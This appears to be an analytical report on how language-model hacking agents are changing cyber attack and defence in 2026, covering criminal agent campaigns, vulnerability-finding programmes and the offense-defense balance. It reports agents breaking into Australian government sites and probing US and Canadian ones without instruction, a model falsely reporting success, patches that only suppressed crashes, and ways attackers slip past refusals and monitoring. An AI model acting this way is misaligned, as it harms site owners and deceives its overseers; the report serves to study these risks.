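Attacks on PaperCut, a program that manages printers, show how little time defenders may have to respond. In late August, attackers combined two zero-day flaws in the program. Within a day of the flaws' disclosure, security researchers had used language models to write working exploits. After four days, attackers who had probably built their exploits with language models began a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations. In one of them, the attacker gained control of the whole network within minutes of getting in.

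In the earlier model of patching, if owners patch half of the remaining systems every 43 days, 98 per cent are still unpatched after one day and 94 per cent after four. Even if they patched half of the remaining systems every two and a half days, 76 per cent would be unpatched after one day. An attacker who takes a day to write an exploit will therefore find most systems unpatched, and a three-day deadline like CISA's for the most dangerous flaws helps only the owners whom the attacker has not yet reached.

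### How soon after release?

Cairn was public by 23 April 2026, when Gen Agent Trust Hub's *cairn-ai-pentest* (2026) reviewed an add-on with instructions to download it. The add-on let agents choose and run existing tools, including sqlmap. SourcePulse's *Cairn*, an entry in a software directory, listed the project as one month old in late May, by which time more than 1,200 users had marked it as a favourite. The earliest sign of criminal use is the server in Gambit's September report. The lag between Cairn's release and its criminal use was thus six months at most, and probably less, because the attacker had installed Cairn before Gambit recovered the server.

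Havij's lag was at most about 15 months, more than twice the maximum for Cairn. This does not show that criminals took up Cairn faster, because both figures are upper limits and the true lag could have been a few weeks in each case. Investigators could also see Cairn's use much more clearly, because its users left their panels open, whereas a criminal running Havij on a home computer left only traces in the victims' logs. Some of the difference between the two figures therefore comes from how soon outsiders noticed.

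exploit_agent resembles the mass-injection program of 2008. It has no known public release, so attackers had it from the start. As for the technique itself, Fang's group published its experiments with hacking agents in February 2024, and 21 months passed before Anthropic's report. Here the delay had little to do with attackers' willingness. The models of early 2024 were too weak for there to be much worth adopting. Once a capable model exists, an attacker can put it into an old harness in an afternoon.

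### How good is the evidence?

Most of these cases became public because an attacker was careless or because a company saw them through its own products.

| Case | How it came to light | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked campaign, 2025 | Anthropic saw its own model in use | Anthropic |
| Zero-day exploit, May 2026 | Google discovered the exploit | Google |
| Aurora member, August 2026 | Open directory of the attacker's files | CloudSEK and Gambit |
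| Online marketplaces, September 2026 | Gambit recovered the attacker's server | Gambit |
| Cairn, October 2026 | Control panels without a login | NorForge and Reuters |
| exploit_agent, November 2026 | Exposed server | Google |

In another case, the agent gave its operator away by starting a file server in its home directory, which let Unit 42 read the attacker's tools, settings and session logs. Google says the frameworks leave a noisy trail when they run unrestricted, which for now makes them easier to detect. Attackers who keep their agents quiet are missing from the table, and nobody knows how many there are.

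Because the operator was careless, Fagerland could read the operator's instructions and follow the agents step by step, whereas the regulator and the FBI had to reconstruct the use of sqlmap from victims' logs. Much of the record consists of the agents' own reports, though, and Anthropic's case showed that a model may falsely report success. NorForge checked some of the break-ins directly, and victims confirmed a few more, but most of the 100 companies never answered Reuters.

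The firms in the table also have products to sell. On the day Google published its November findings, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) promoted a Google defence product alongside them. Anthropic sells the model that the state-linked group used, so its report admitting the misuse also advertised the model's abilities. Such companies have reason to pick the most striking cases and call each a turning point, though they have little reason to invent cases, since rivals and victims could expose them. Cairn is the best supported of the large cases because Reuters, which sells no security products, reviewed the panels itself.

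This evidence doesn't show what share of attackers use agents. Satter reports that the security company Bitsight found talk of autonomous agents surging on criminal forums in October, but how much criminals discuss agents is a poor guide to how many use them. The twenty-odd panels run by careless operators show that agents had spread beyond one or two pioneers, but there could have been a few dozen criminal users worldwide or many thousands.

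### Novices, criminals and states again

Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that well-resourced state groups still have an advantage in long, sophisticated operations, while AI lets smaller criminal groups do some of the work without a specialist. Scanners and injection tools had a similar effect, helping criminals who ran mass attacks more than they helped states.

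It is less clear how much agents help novices. Havij let a beginner copy a database from a site with a simple flaw, but it was no help against a site without one. An agent can keep looking for other flaws, and the case of the intruder who breached 14 companies suggests that some beginners are already benefiting. The Cairn operator, however, ran 14 panels and automatically fed them a checked list of shops, so this was probably someone with real technical ability who no longer used it on the break-ins themselves. Working hours used to limit how many victims such a person could attack. In the Cairn campaign the limit was closer to the token budget, and many criminals could afford $5,000.

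## Language-model agents in defenders' hands

Agents can save defenders as much searching as they saved the Cairn operator. But defenders also have to fix the vulnerabilities the agents find, and most of the delay has been in fixing them.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a competition called the AI Cyber Challenge, in which forty-two teams built systems to find and repair flaws in open-source programs without human help. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. The programs were real and included curl, but the organisers had planted most of the flaws. They modelled these on old flaws without copying them, so that a language model could not reproduce the answers from its training data. A correct patch earned up to six points, and proof of a flaw earned up to two.

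DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), up from 37 and 25 per cent in the semi-final a year earlier. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. They also found 18 real flaws and wrote patches for 11. A later analysis, *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), counts 25 real flaws and 12 patches.

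DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts every accepted proof, patch or assessment of a report as a separate success, so DARPA's figure of about $152 per task is lower than the cost of finding and fixing a flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. One good system would cost less than seven teams working on the same problems.

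Language models were only partly responsible for the results. Zhang's group ran an ordinary fuzzer, a program that feeds software altered inputs until it crashes, which found 34 of the 63 planted flaws without a model. The contestants found 22 that the fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit most of these to the models' ability to read code. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored almost 80 per cent more than the runner-up, largely because its system kept running while those in second and third place stopped working partway through.

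The patches were less reliable than the automatic tests suggested. Zhang's group gave two simpler agents proof of each planted flaw and asked them to repair it. One of them, Claude Code, produced patches that passed every automatic test for 53 of the 63 flaws, but human reviewers rejected 20 of these. They also rejected 26 of the other agent's 57 passing patches. Some patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause. For example, an agent might stop an endless loop by limiting the number of repetitions.

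Running the two agents' models cost $341, and checking their patches by hand took two person-weeks. An owner who skipped that check would think Claude Code had fixed 84 per cent of the flaws, when it had fixed 52 per cent. The agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Today's agents probably make fewer such mistakes, but somebody still has to find them.

### Project Glasswing's head start

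On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its Claude Mythos Preview model before any general release. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. By late May the project had about 50 partners, and the Cloud Security Alliance reports that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined later.

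Farmer and Venema gave selected experts SATAN 40 days before its release. Glasswing's head start is harder to measure, because attackers could use another model if it was as good as Mythos Preview. On 14 May, 37 days after the launch, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as powerful. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that some comparisons with OpenAI's models used an early version of Mythos Preview. Epoch estimated that the version partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, and that the ordinary GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. That would give the partners a lead of four or five months over anyone using GPT-5.5, although the margin of error on the seven-month estimate runs from three to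 13 months.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. XBOW, which sells a penetration-testing agent, called the model a "significant step up" on its own test of web exploits.

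The number of serious flaws published by 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Epoch AI asked whether the better model or the extra money explained the increase. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use, so the partners were searching much harder than before, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, which several AI scanners had already examined, Mythos Preview reported five flaws, and the maintainers confirmed one, which was of low severity.

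Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly better at writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws probably came from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. Its advantage in judging severity now looks doubtful. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the published findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

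### Found, reported and fixed

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The table compares its public totals on two dates. The first totals are those quoted by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and in Anthropic's May report. The second come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
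| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. Candidates are therefore a poor measure of what is wrong with the software, and the reported flaws are a better starting point.

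The security writer Bruce Schneier found the May figures suspicious. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was withholding details. Anthropic said that it was following the industry custom of giving maintainers 90 days before publication, that it had probably missed some patches, and that maintainers were overloaded.

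By November, the 90-day window explains much less of the missing patches. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those 1,596 reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of those reports may never need a patch, because maintainers had asked Anthropic to send 1,129 reports without checking them first.

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. If the reports had stopped in November, maintainers would have needed almost four years at that rate to patch the remaining flaws. A better scanner had the same effect on the company in the earlier example, whose staff could fix only 50 flaws a month.

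Findings also wait at Anthropic before they reach maintainers. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 of the findings they reviewed had reached maintainers. Some of the remaining 4,000 or so are duplicates or already fixed, and the rest are real flaws that maintainers may not know about. Garrity found 18 cases in which maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it, which suggests that attackers could also find these flaws independently.

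Garrity's employer, the security company VulnCheck, drew a harsher conclusion in November. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixed flaws, only 15 more than in September. Those figures come from Anthropic's public list of individual findings, where many details stay secret until the disclosure window closes. The total on Anthropic's dashboard rose by 208 over roughly the same period, from 421 to 629. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the criticism against the dashboard and found part of it justified and part based on a misreading, and also notes that outsiders cannot see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

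VulnCheck also questions whether the flaws matter to attackers, who had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. But that rate, one in 221, is higher than the rate of roughly one in 500 for all flaws published in 2026. Two cases are too few to show that Anthropic's findings are more dangerous than average, but they give no reason to think the findings are less dangerous. One of the two was a SQL injection flaw in the website-publishing program Ghost that let a visitor without an account read the database.

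### Maintainers, embargoes and small organisations

Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average, though that average presumably excludes the many still unpatched.

In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, which bypasses Anthropic's own queue by sending reports straight to projects that sign up, without human review. Maintainers learn of flaws sooner but have to check the reports themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws.

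The maintainers of curl signed up, and on 5 November they received one e-mail claiming 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, says Claude had rated one of them medium and 44 low, and had added 23 ordinary bugs. By VulnCheck's count, curl had published 34 of the reports by 9 November. It had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and left nine undecided. It had therefore rejected about three quarters of the 25 it had judged.

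Anthropic's outside firms, by contrast, confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed. One reason for the difference is that the firms count a bug as real even if the maintainers would never fix it, for instance because users can't normally reach the affected code. Also, curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, so few serious flaws may be left in it. Stenberg did not seem to regret signing up. The reports explained how to reproduce each problem and often suggested a patch, and other people with capable models would probably have found the same flaws and reported them one by one.

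Other maintainers have taken time off. The OpenJS Foundation, which assigns CVE numbers for JavaScript projects, stopped all its security work from 17 September to 6 October 2026, following a similar break at curl. Gascón (2026) explains in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the checking and patching for JavaScript software. The foundation published 34 CVEs that September, its highest monthly total so far, even though it paused this work for the second half of the month.

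Maintainers usually keep a flaw secret while they work on a patch. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that this secrecy now protects users less, because an agent can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. Madhavapeddy wants projects to patch and release faster. This would help, but it would also leave less time for testing, and the wrong patches in Zhang's study had all passed their automatic tests.

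Anthropic sells a service, Claude Security, that scans a customer's code and proposes repairs. In its first three weeks of public testing, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers. It did not say how many of the repaired flaws were serious or how many flaws the service had found, so the share repaired is unknown.

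Most of this help goes to large organisations. Claude Security is part of a subscription for big companies, and OSS Scanner accepts established projects that many others depend on. In August Anthropic began using a newer model, Mythos 5, to scan code for its customers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026), customers receive the model's results but cannot use it directly. Anthropic also promised $35 million in credits for open-source security.

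A small shop benefits when the maker of its software releases a patch and somebody installs it. If the flaw is in code that a contractor wrote for the shop ten years ago, these programmes are unlikely to cover it. The shop could run an agent itself, since DARPA's finalists agreed to publish their systems for free. But the finalists had budgets of hundreds of dollars per task, and Axios reports that even early users of Mythos Preview needed people to direct the work and check the results.

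### Attack and defence in the same match

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) compared attackers and defenders more directly by having agents play 23 matches of 15 minutes each on the training platform Hack The Box. Two teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each team had one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack the opponent's. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. The defender had full control of its machine, while the attacker had only a network address.

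| Result | Out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got in | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender also kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and nobody got in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders patched a flaw about twice as often as attackers got in, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (*p* = 0.019). The difference disappeared once defenders also had to keep the machine's services running. Several defending agents had broken something by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. Real owners test patches before installing them to avoid this kind of damage.

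The study had only 46 results on each side, so it does not show that attack and defence are equally easy. The true rates could differ by 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour or 22 in the attackers'. The strictest measure also understates how many machines survived. Attackers never got into 33 of the 46, but on 26 of those the defender had patched nothing or had failed to keep everything running. Most of the 33 survived because the attacker failed, and a stronger attacker might have entered many of them.

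The matches also took away some of each side's usual advantages. Real defenders may have months to prepare, and real attackers can try again after 15 minutes, although another attempt helps little when a flaw is too hard for the model. People sometimes had to redirect the agents. Two of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software they tested and recommends it to defenders.

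Balassone and colleagues present their results as a counterexample to the claim that AI inherently favours attackers. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) find that claim more convincing. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, they argue that a shortage of skilled people used to protect obscure systems, because tailoring an attack to each one cost too much, and that agents remove this protection.

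Zhuo and colleagues propose that defenders build attacking agents to predict which flaws criminals would use. This carries the same risk as releasing SATAN, since the agents would be just as useful to criminals. The researchers would therefore confine the agents to monitored test networks and use the findings to train other agents that can only defend. The plan depends on keeping the attacking agents from leaking. Farmer could not keep an early copy of SATAN from Mitnick, and a leaked agent would be far more useful to an intruder than SATAN was.

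### Who has adopted agents faster so far

The dates of first use are too close to show whether attackers or defenders started first. DARPA's contestants were running agents against planted flaws by August 2024, but only in a competition, not in regular use. OpenAI launched a defensive agent called Aardvark in late 2025, and TechInformed's *Anthropic adds AI vulnerability scanning to Claude Code* reports that Amazon and Microsoft had deployed agents internally by around February 2026. Anthropic reported the first large attack campaign in November 2025. Either side may have started earlier without announcing it. Defenders did get Mythos Preview first, perhaps by several months.

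More defenders than attackers are known to use agents. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic announces Claude Security public beta to find and fix software vulnerabilities* (2026), Anthropic said in April that hundreds of organisations had used Claude Security since February. At most a few dozen attackers are known to have used agents. These counts don't show which side has the higher rate of adoption, because the hundreds are a tiny fraction of all organisations, some may have used the product only once, and the total number of attackers is unknown. Surveying organisations on how often they test or repair software with agents would measure adoption among defenders.

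Defenders have probably examined the software behind far more of the web than attackers have. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, about as many as the 1,200 sites in the largest Cairn campaign, but a single open-source library may run on thousands of sites. Attackers may still be ahead on sites' own code and settings, because Cairn's agents tested live shops as their owners had built them.

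Defenders probably also lead in the number of flaws fixed before attackers reach them, at least in widely used software. Mozilla, open-source maintainers and Claude Security's customers have together reported about 3,000 repairs, and Glasswing's other partners have made more that outsiders cannot count. Nobody knows how many of those flaws attackers would have found, or how many users have installed the patches. A browser that updates itself delivers the fixes to its users within days. But agents have so far probably helped attackers more than defenders on neglected sites, which have always been the easiest targets.

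## Where the comparison with scanners fails

Neglected websites are the easiest targets for people with agents, as they were for people with scanners. But the two kinds of tool differ in at least seven ways. Some of the differences favour attackers, some favour defenders, and one brings in intruders who are neither.

### Adapting to the target

A website owner who fixes everything a scanner reports is fairly safe from attackers with the same scanner. Agents weaken that protection because they change their plans when a test fails and can find flaws that no one has listed.

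This was one reason for the alarm in Schneier, Adkins and Evron's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025). The three security specialists thought that attackers already had the advantage and that AI might make it overwhelming. In their view, average criminals could buy once-rare expertise even if agents outdid skilled people only in speed, scale, scope or sophistication. They also argued that owners could no longer count on having time to patch a published flaw, or on keeping attackers away by withholding its details. The exploit_agent program later provided evidence for both points by working out flaws from patches.

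Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, was more sceptical. Sanabria argued that criminals want easy money and have little need to ask a model for new flaws, because flaws that are years old still let them run commands on plenty of servers. Sanabria had seen no increase in the use of zero-days by mid-September. Google's figures, published two weeks later, showed an increase, so that part of the argument is out of date. But known flaws accounted for most of the growth in exploitation, as Sanabria's reasoning would predict. Sanabria also expected criminals to take up AI quickly once it could carry out a whole attack, and the largest Cairn campaign began nine days after the post.

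Adaptability clearly favours attackers on sites with custom code that nobody has examined, since the Cairn operator's agents broke into such sites. In widely used software it probably favours defenders, because a developer like Mozilla can search its own code for flaws first and send the fix to every user.

### Hacking ability inside a general model

In 1995 an intruder had to hear about the scanner SATAN, download it and find a machine that could run it. People get a language model as a programming assistant or office tool, and its hacking ability comes with it. A member of the Aurora ransomware operation used an ordinary commercial coding assistant during break-ins.

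Developers can't easily remove a model's ability to find and exploit flaws. Zhuo and colleagues point out that this work resembles software development, which many customers pay for. A developer can filter known exploits out of the training data, but the model can still construct an attack by reasoning about how a program works. An agent can also look up missing information during a task.

General models could also reach many of the website owners whom scanners missed, since far more people build websites than attack them. A freelance web developer who never installed Nessus may have a coding agent open all day, and could ask it to check a client's login form. But a busy developer, unlike an attacker, often has no reason to ask about flaws. Many of the UK businesses that did nothing to look for security risks could already have used a free scanner.

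For now this difference probably favours attackers, though the evidence is thin. It could come to favour defenders if coding assistants checked for flaws without being asked, much as frameworks use parameterised queries by default. The difference also makes adoption harder to measure, because there is no separate download to count.

### Hosted models and the open-weight lag

Christopher Klaus could limit the commercial version of ISS to particular networks, but he could not watch what buyers did with it. The developer of a hosted model can watch what users do with it, because every request passes through the developer's servers. The developer can also train the model to refuse some requests, screen the rest with another program, investigate suspicious sessions and close accounts.

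A model's developer can also verify users. A penetration tester might prove their identity and employer, and the developer would then relax the refusals for that tester's account. Project Glasswing went further by limiting a model to approved organisations. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) likewise recommend in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* that defenders get earlier or broader access than everyone else.

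Monitoring has had some success. Anthropic discovered the state-linked campaign of 2025 because the attackers were using its model, though by then they had broken into several organisations. Zhuo and colleagues explain why such measures let attacks through. Screening programs mostly look for harmful intent in a single request or answer, while an attack can consist of many steps that each look harmless. Users also keep finding new ways to get around models' refusals. Verification establishes who opened an account, not who is using it, so a criminal with a stolen access key has the same privileges as the customer who passed the check.

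None of these controls works on an open-weight model. The developer cannot update the model's safeguards after release, and Zhuo and colleagues note that a small amount of cheap retraining can stop it from refusing requests. Hosting therefore protects owners only while open-weight models are weaker than hosted ones.

Open-weight models currently lag the best closed models at cyber tasks by about half a year. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Barry found that the strongest open-weight model at these tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In an earlier comparison using GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two estimates come from different tests, so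 the slightly longer recent figure does not show that the gap is widening again.

AISI estimates that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, models six to seven months ahead can complete tasks about 2.4 to 2.8 times as long. If downloadable models stay that far behind, anyone should be able to download one as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027.

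A model that is half a year behind can still be dangerous. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox. Firefox's code is public, so a security fix can appear there before users receive the release that contains it. In the meantime, anyone can study the fix and work out the flaw, and even users who install every update immediately are exposed. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, and each exploit needed only one click from the victim.

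Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to train attacking agents, partly because access limits are weak and partly because defenders can find flaws with their current methods but can't predict well how attackers will use them. Such an agent could leak or be stolen, and there is now good reason to doubt that special training is necessary. When Zhuo and colleagues wrote in February 2026, agents still did badly on many attack tests, but by December two general models had solved AISI's Zero Energy range. Defenders may learn as much by studying general models on closed test networks, without building a more dangerous agent.

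There is fairly good evidence that hosting favours defenders, but the advantage from restricting any one model lasts about six months. How much this helps depends on how much defenders fix in that time, and in November most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers still had no known patch.

### Paying for each run

Unlike a scan with a free tool, every agent run costs money. An owner pays to test one site, while an attacker pays for every site on a list, so the cost favours defenders. This cost most protects sites that are worth little to an attacker.

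Zhuo and colleagues think this protection is disappearing. They describe a skilled attacker who wants money and is short of labour. This attacker seeks the largest total profit from many different victims and can tolerate failing most of the time. The Cairn operator, who succeeded in about one of every 12 attempts, fits this description.

They also argue that an exploit costs the same to write however many victims it works on, so attackers have concentrated on popular software. Suppose an attacker expects to earn $50 from each victim. If a specialist charges $20,000 for an exploit, the attacker needs at least 400 reachable victims to break even. If an agent writes the exploit for $1,000, 20 victims are enough. Programs with a few dozen users, which used to be safe because attacking them wasn't profitable, become worth attacking.

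Agents may also increase the value of each break-in. Criminals who hit thousands of victims have usually made the same demand of everyone, because studying each victim took too long. Zhuo and colleagues expect agents to read through a victim's documents and images to find whatever is worth most.

Cost probably still protects the least valuable sites. This may not last, since model prices are falling and some attackers use other people's accounts. If an attempt cost 42 cents instead of about $4.20, at the same success rate, a break-in worth $5 would almost cover the cost of the attempts needed to achieve it.

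### Abilities that change within months

Doupé explained why web scanners miss flaws in much the same way in 2026 as in 2010. Findings about agents go out of date much faster. In 2025, Guo and colleagues reported that most AI-driven attacks on software had taken place only in research, while criminals were already using AI on a large scale to deceive people, for example through phishing. About a year later, criminals were using agents to break into companies.

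A new Nessus plugin usually checks for a recently disclosed flaw, but a new AI model may find one that has been in a website's code for ten years. The site can therefore become easier to attack even though neither its code nor the public list of flaws has changed, and a clean penetration test becomes less reassuring as attackers' models improve.

The side that switches models sooner has an advantage. A criminal can switch almost at once, but a company may need a contract, approval from its lawyers and a safe copy of its systems to test on. Large companies with early access to models are an exception. Attackers probably have the advantage over ordinary system owners, though nobody has measured how quickly either side switches.

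### Agents that write patches

Sqlmap could exploit a vulnerable query to copy a database, but it could not fix the query. An AI agent can do both, which is the clearest way defenders are better off than when they had only scanners. The ability to fix code matters most for old custom software, which no vendor will patch.

Schneier and colleagues described four overlapping stages that defence might go through, and called them speculation. AI would first make individual researchers more productive. Companies would then turn the search for flaws into a routine operation, which they called VulnOps. Next, developers would build the search into software development, so that agents repaired flaws before release. Finally, organisations would use agents to patch products they had bought, without waiting for the vendor.

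Parts of the first three stages already exist, for example at Mozilla and among Claude Security's customers. The last stage could have helped MOVEit's customers only if they had known about the flaw. Schneier and colleagues themselves raise other problems, including whether such a patch would be correct and work with later versions, and who would be liable if it failed.

Human reviewers in Zhang's study found correctness problems even in simpler patches. A patch has to remove the flaw and keep the service running, while an exploit only has to work once.

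*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) is more hopeful. In October 2026 a run of critical flaws became public in PHP, the code-hosting platform GitLab and other widely used software, and people began to speak of "Black October". Lambert expected the number of flaws found to keep rising for a long time. Lambert's best guess, though, was that more people and money were going into patching, and that the strain on emergency responders was a sign that the system was working. But responders would also be strained if the system were failing, so the number of organisations breached through the October flaws would be better evidence.

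AI agents almost certainly help defenders write patches. The size of the benefit is much less certain, because somebody still has to ask for each patch, check it and install it.

### Attacks nobody asked for

A scanner that accidentally reached other people's networks did not break into them, but in 2026 agents attacked government websites even though their developers had not instructed them to.

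#### The Australian Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI had an internal agent research Australia's spending on medicines. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a public statistics website belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health insurance scheme.

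OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server through the site's public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of the program's files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or passwords, deleted data, or kept a way back in. The Australian government also found no sign that anyone's medical records had been accessed, and Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, notes that the statistics portal was separate from the system holding those records.

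OpenAI discovered the breach 54 days after it happened. The company had begun searching the records of billions of training and test runs for similar incidents after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI took another 30 days to notify Services Australia, by emailing an address where members of the public report security flaws. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. The flaw had presumably been open to other intruders for the 84 days between the breach and the email.

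Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government sites without authorisation. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the incidents also affected the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. OpenAI said it had delayed telling the government because it wanted to give a full account, but that it should have shared its early findings. Stone argues that even if the company never intended the break-in, it was responsible for telling the government once it knew.

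The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* came to a similar conclusion, judging both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also faulted the government's procedures, which worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise an incident like this one. The department expected more such incidents and recommended that the government consider making AI companies report them within a fixed time. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the government accepted every recommendation in November but did not create a reporting duty or set a date for one.

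#### Probes of US and Canadian sites

The evidence from North America comes mainly from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches pages on request and keeps copies. Agents had used it to reach other sites, which left a public record. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined that record in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, a report from the research organisation Transluce.

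On 17 June, a day or two before the Medicare breach, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Education Department site with statistics on civil rights in schools. They entered a series of odd values where the site expected a state's number, and about 40 seconds later tried a basic SQL injection, which failed. The department said it had seen no effect on its services.

The requests matched a question in a Google test of web research about which of four states had the most school counsellors per student reported as a victim of racial harassment. The agents had therefore probably been asked to find a statistic, and their developer may have been grading them on whether they found it. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". Smalley and Greig include the attempt in their account of OpenAI's incidents.

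On 28 May and 9 June, agents sent 899 requests to the collection search of Library and Archives Canada, apparently looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of these, or 1.4 per cent, contained simple attacks, which seem to have failed. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute this activity to OpenAI, although the methods resembled those of agents they had linked to the company. Canada said there was no indication that anyone had compromised its systems, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026).

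Agents also used aggressive methods short of hacking on other US sites, including those of the White House, the Justice Department and agencies in five states. Some of this activity broke the sites' terms of use. Cable and colleagues found no case in these records where an agent obtained non-public information.

#### Intruders without a motive

In these incidents, the agents tried to break into sites that held an answer they were looking for. A thief would have little use for the data, which included century-old divorce records and a table of school counsellors. The incidents therefore don't fit the rule that an attack is worth making only if the likely profit exceeds the cost. Unprompted attacks threaten sites that criminals would ignore, so owners can't judge the danger by what a thief could sell.

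These attacks do not directly help criminals either, and a developer that discovers one can tell the owner about the flaw, as OpenAI eventually did. The known damage is small. OpenAI has admitted several attacks, and Anthropic disclosed in July that its agents had compromised at least three organisations, but how often such attacks happen is unknown. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by searching old records, and the North American attempts came to light because the agents happened to use a public archive.

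OpenAI says it now blocks live internet access in the research environments concerned and gives agents stored copies of web pages instead. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff to the Australian break-in. These measures should help during training and testing, but many customers use agents because they can work on the live web. Aviv Nahum, who runs a security company, told Smalley and Greig that a system should not be responsible for containing itself, and called for independent enforcement and strong isolation.

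### What happens as both sides search harder

Guo and colleagues expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. They found that AI had so far influenced attack more than defence, and that defenders hardly used it to sort and repair flaws. They thought safer software design, better testing of models and wider use of AI in defence could eventually reverse the balance. Defenders have since used agents for thousands of repairs, so one of the weaknesses they identified has begun to shrink. The matches on Hack The Box also showed no clear advantage for attackers.

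In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked more generally how the balance between offense and defense changes when both sides invest more. In their simple model of attacks on software, increased investment by both sides helps attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

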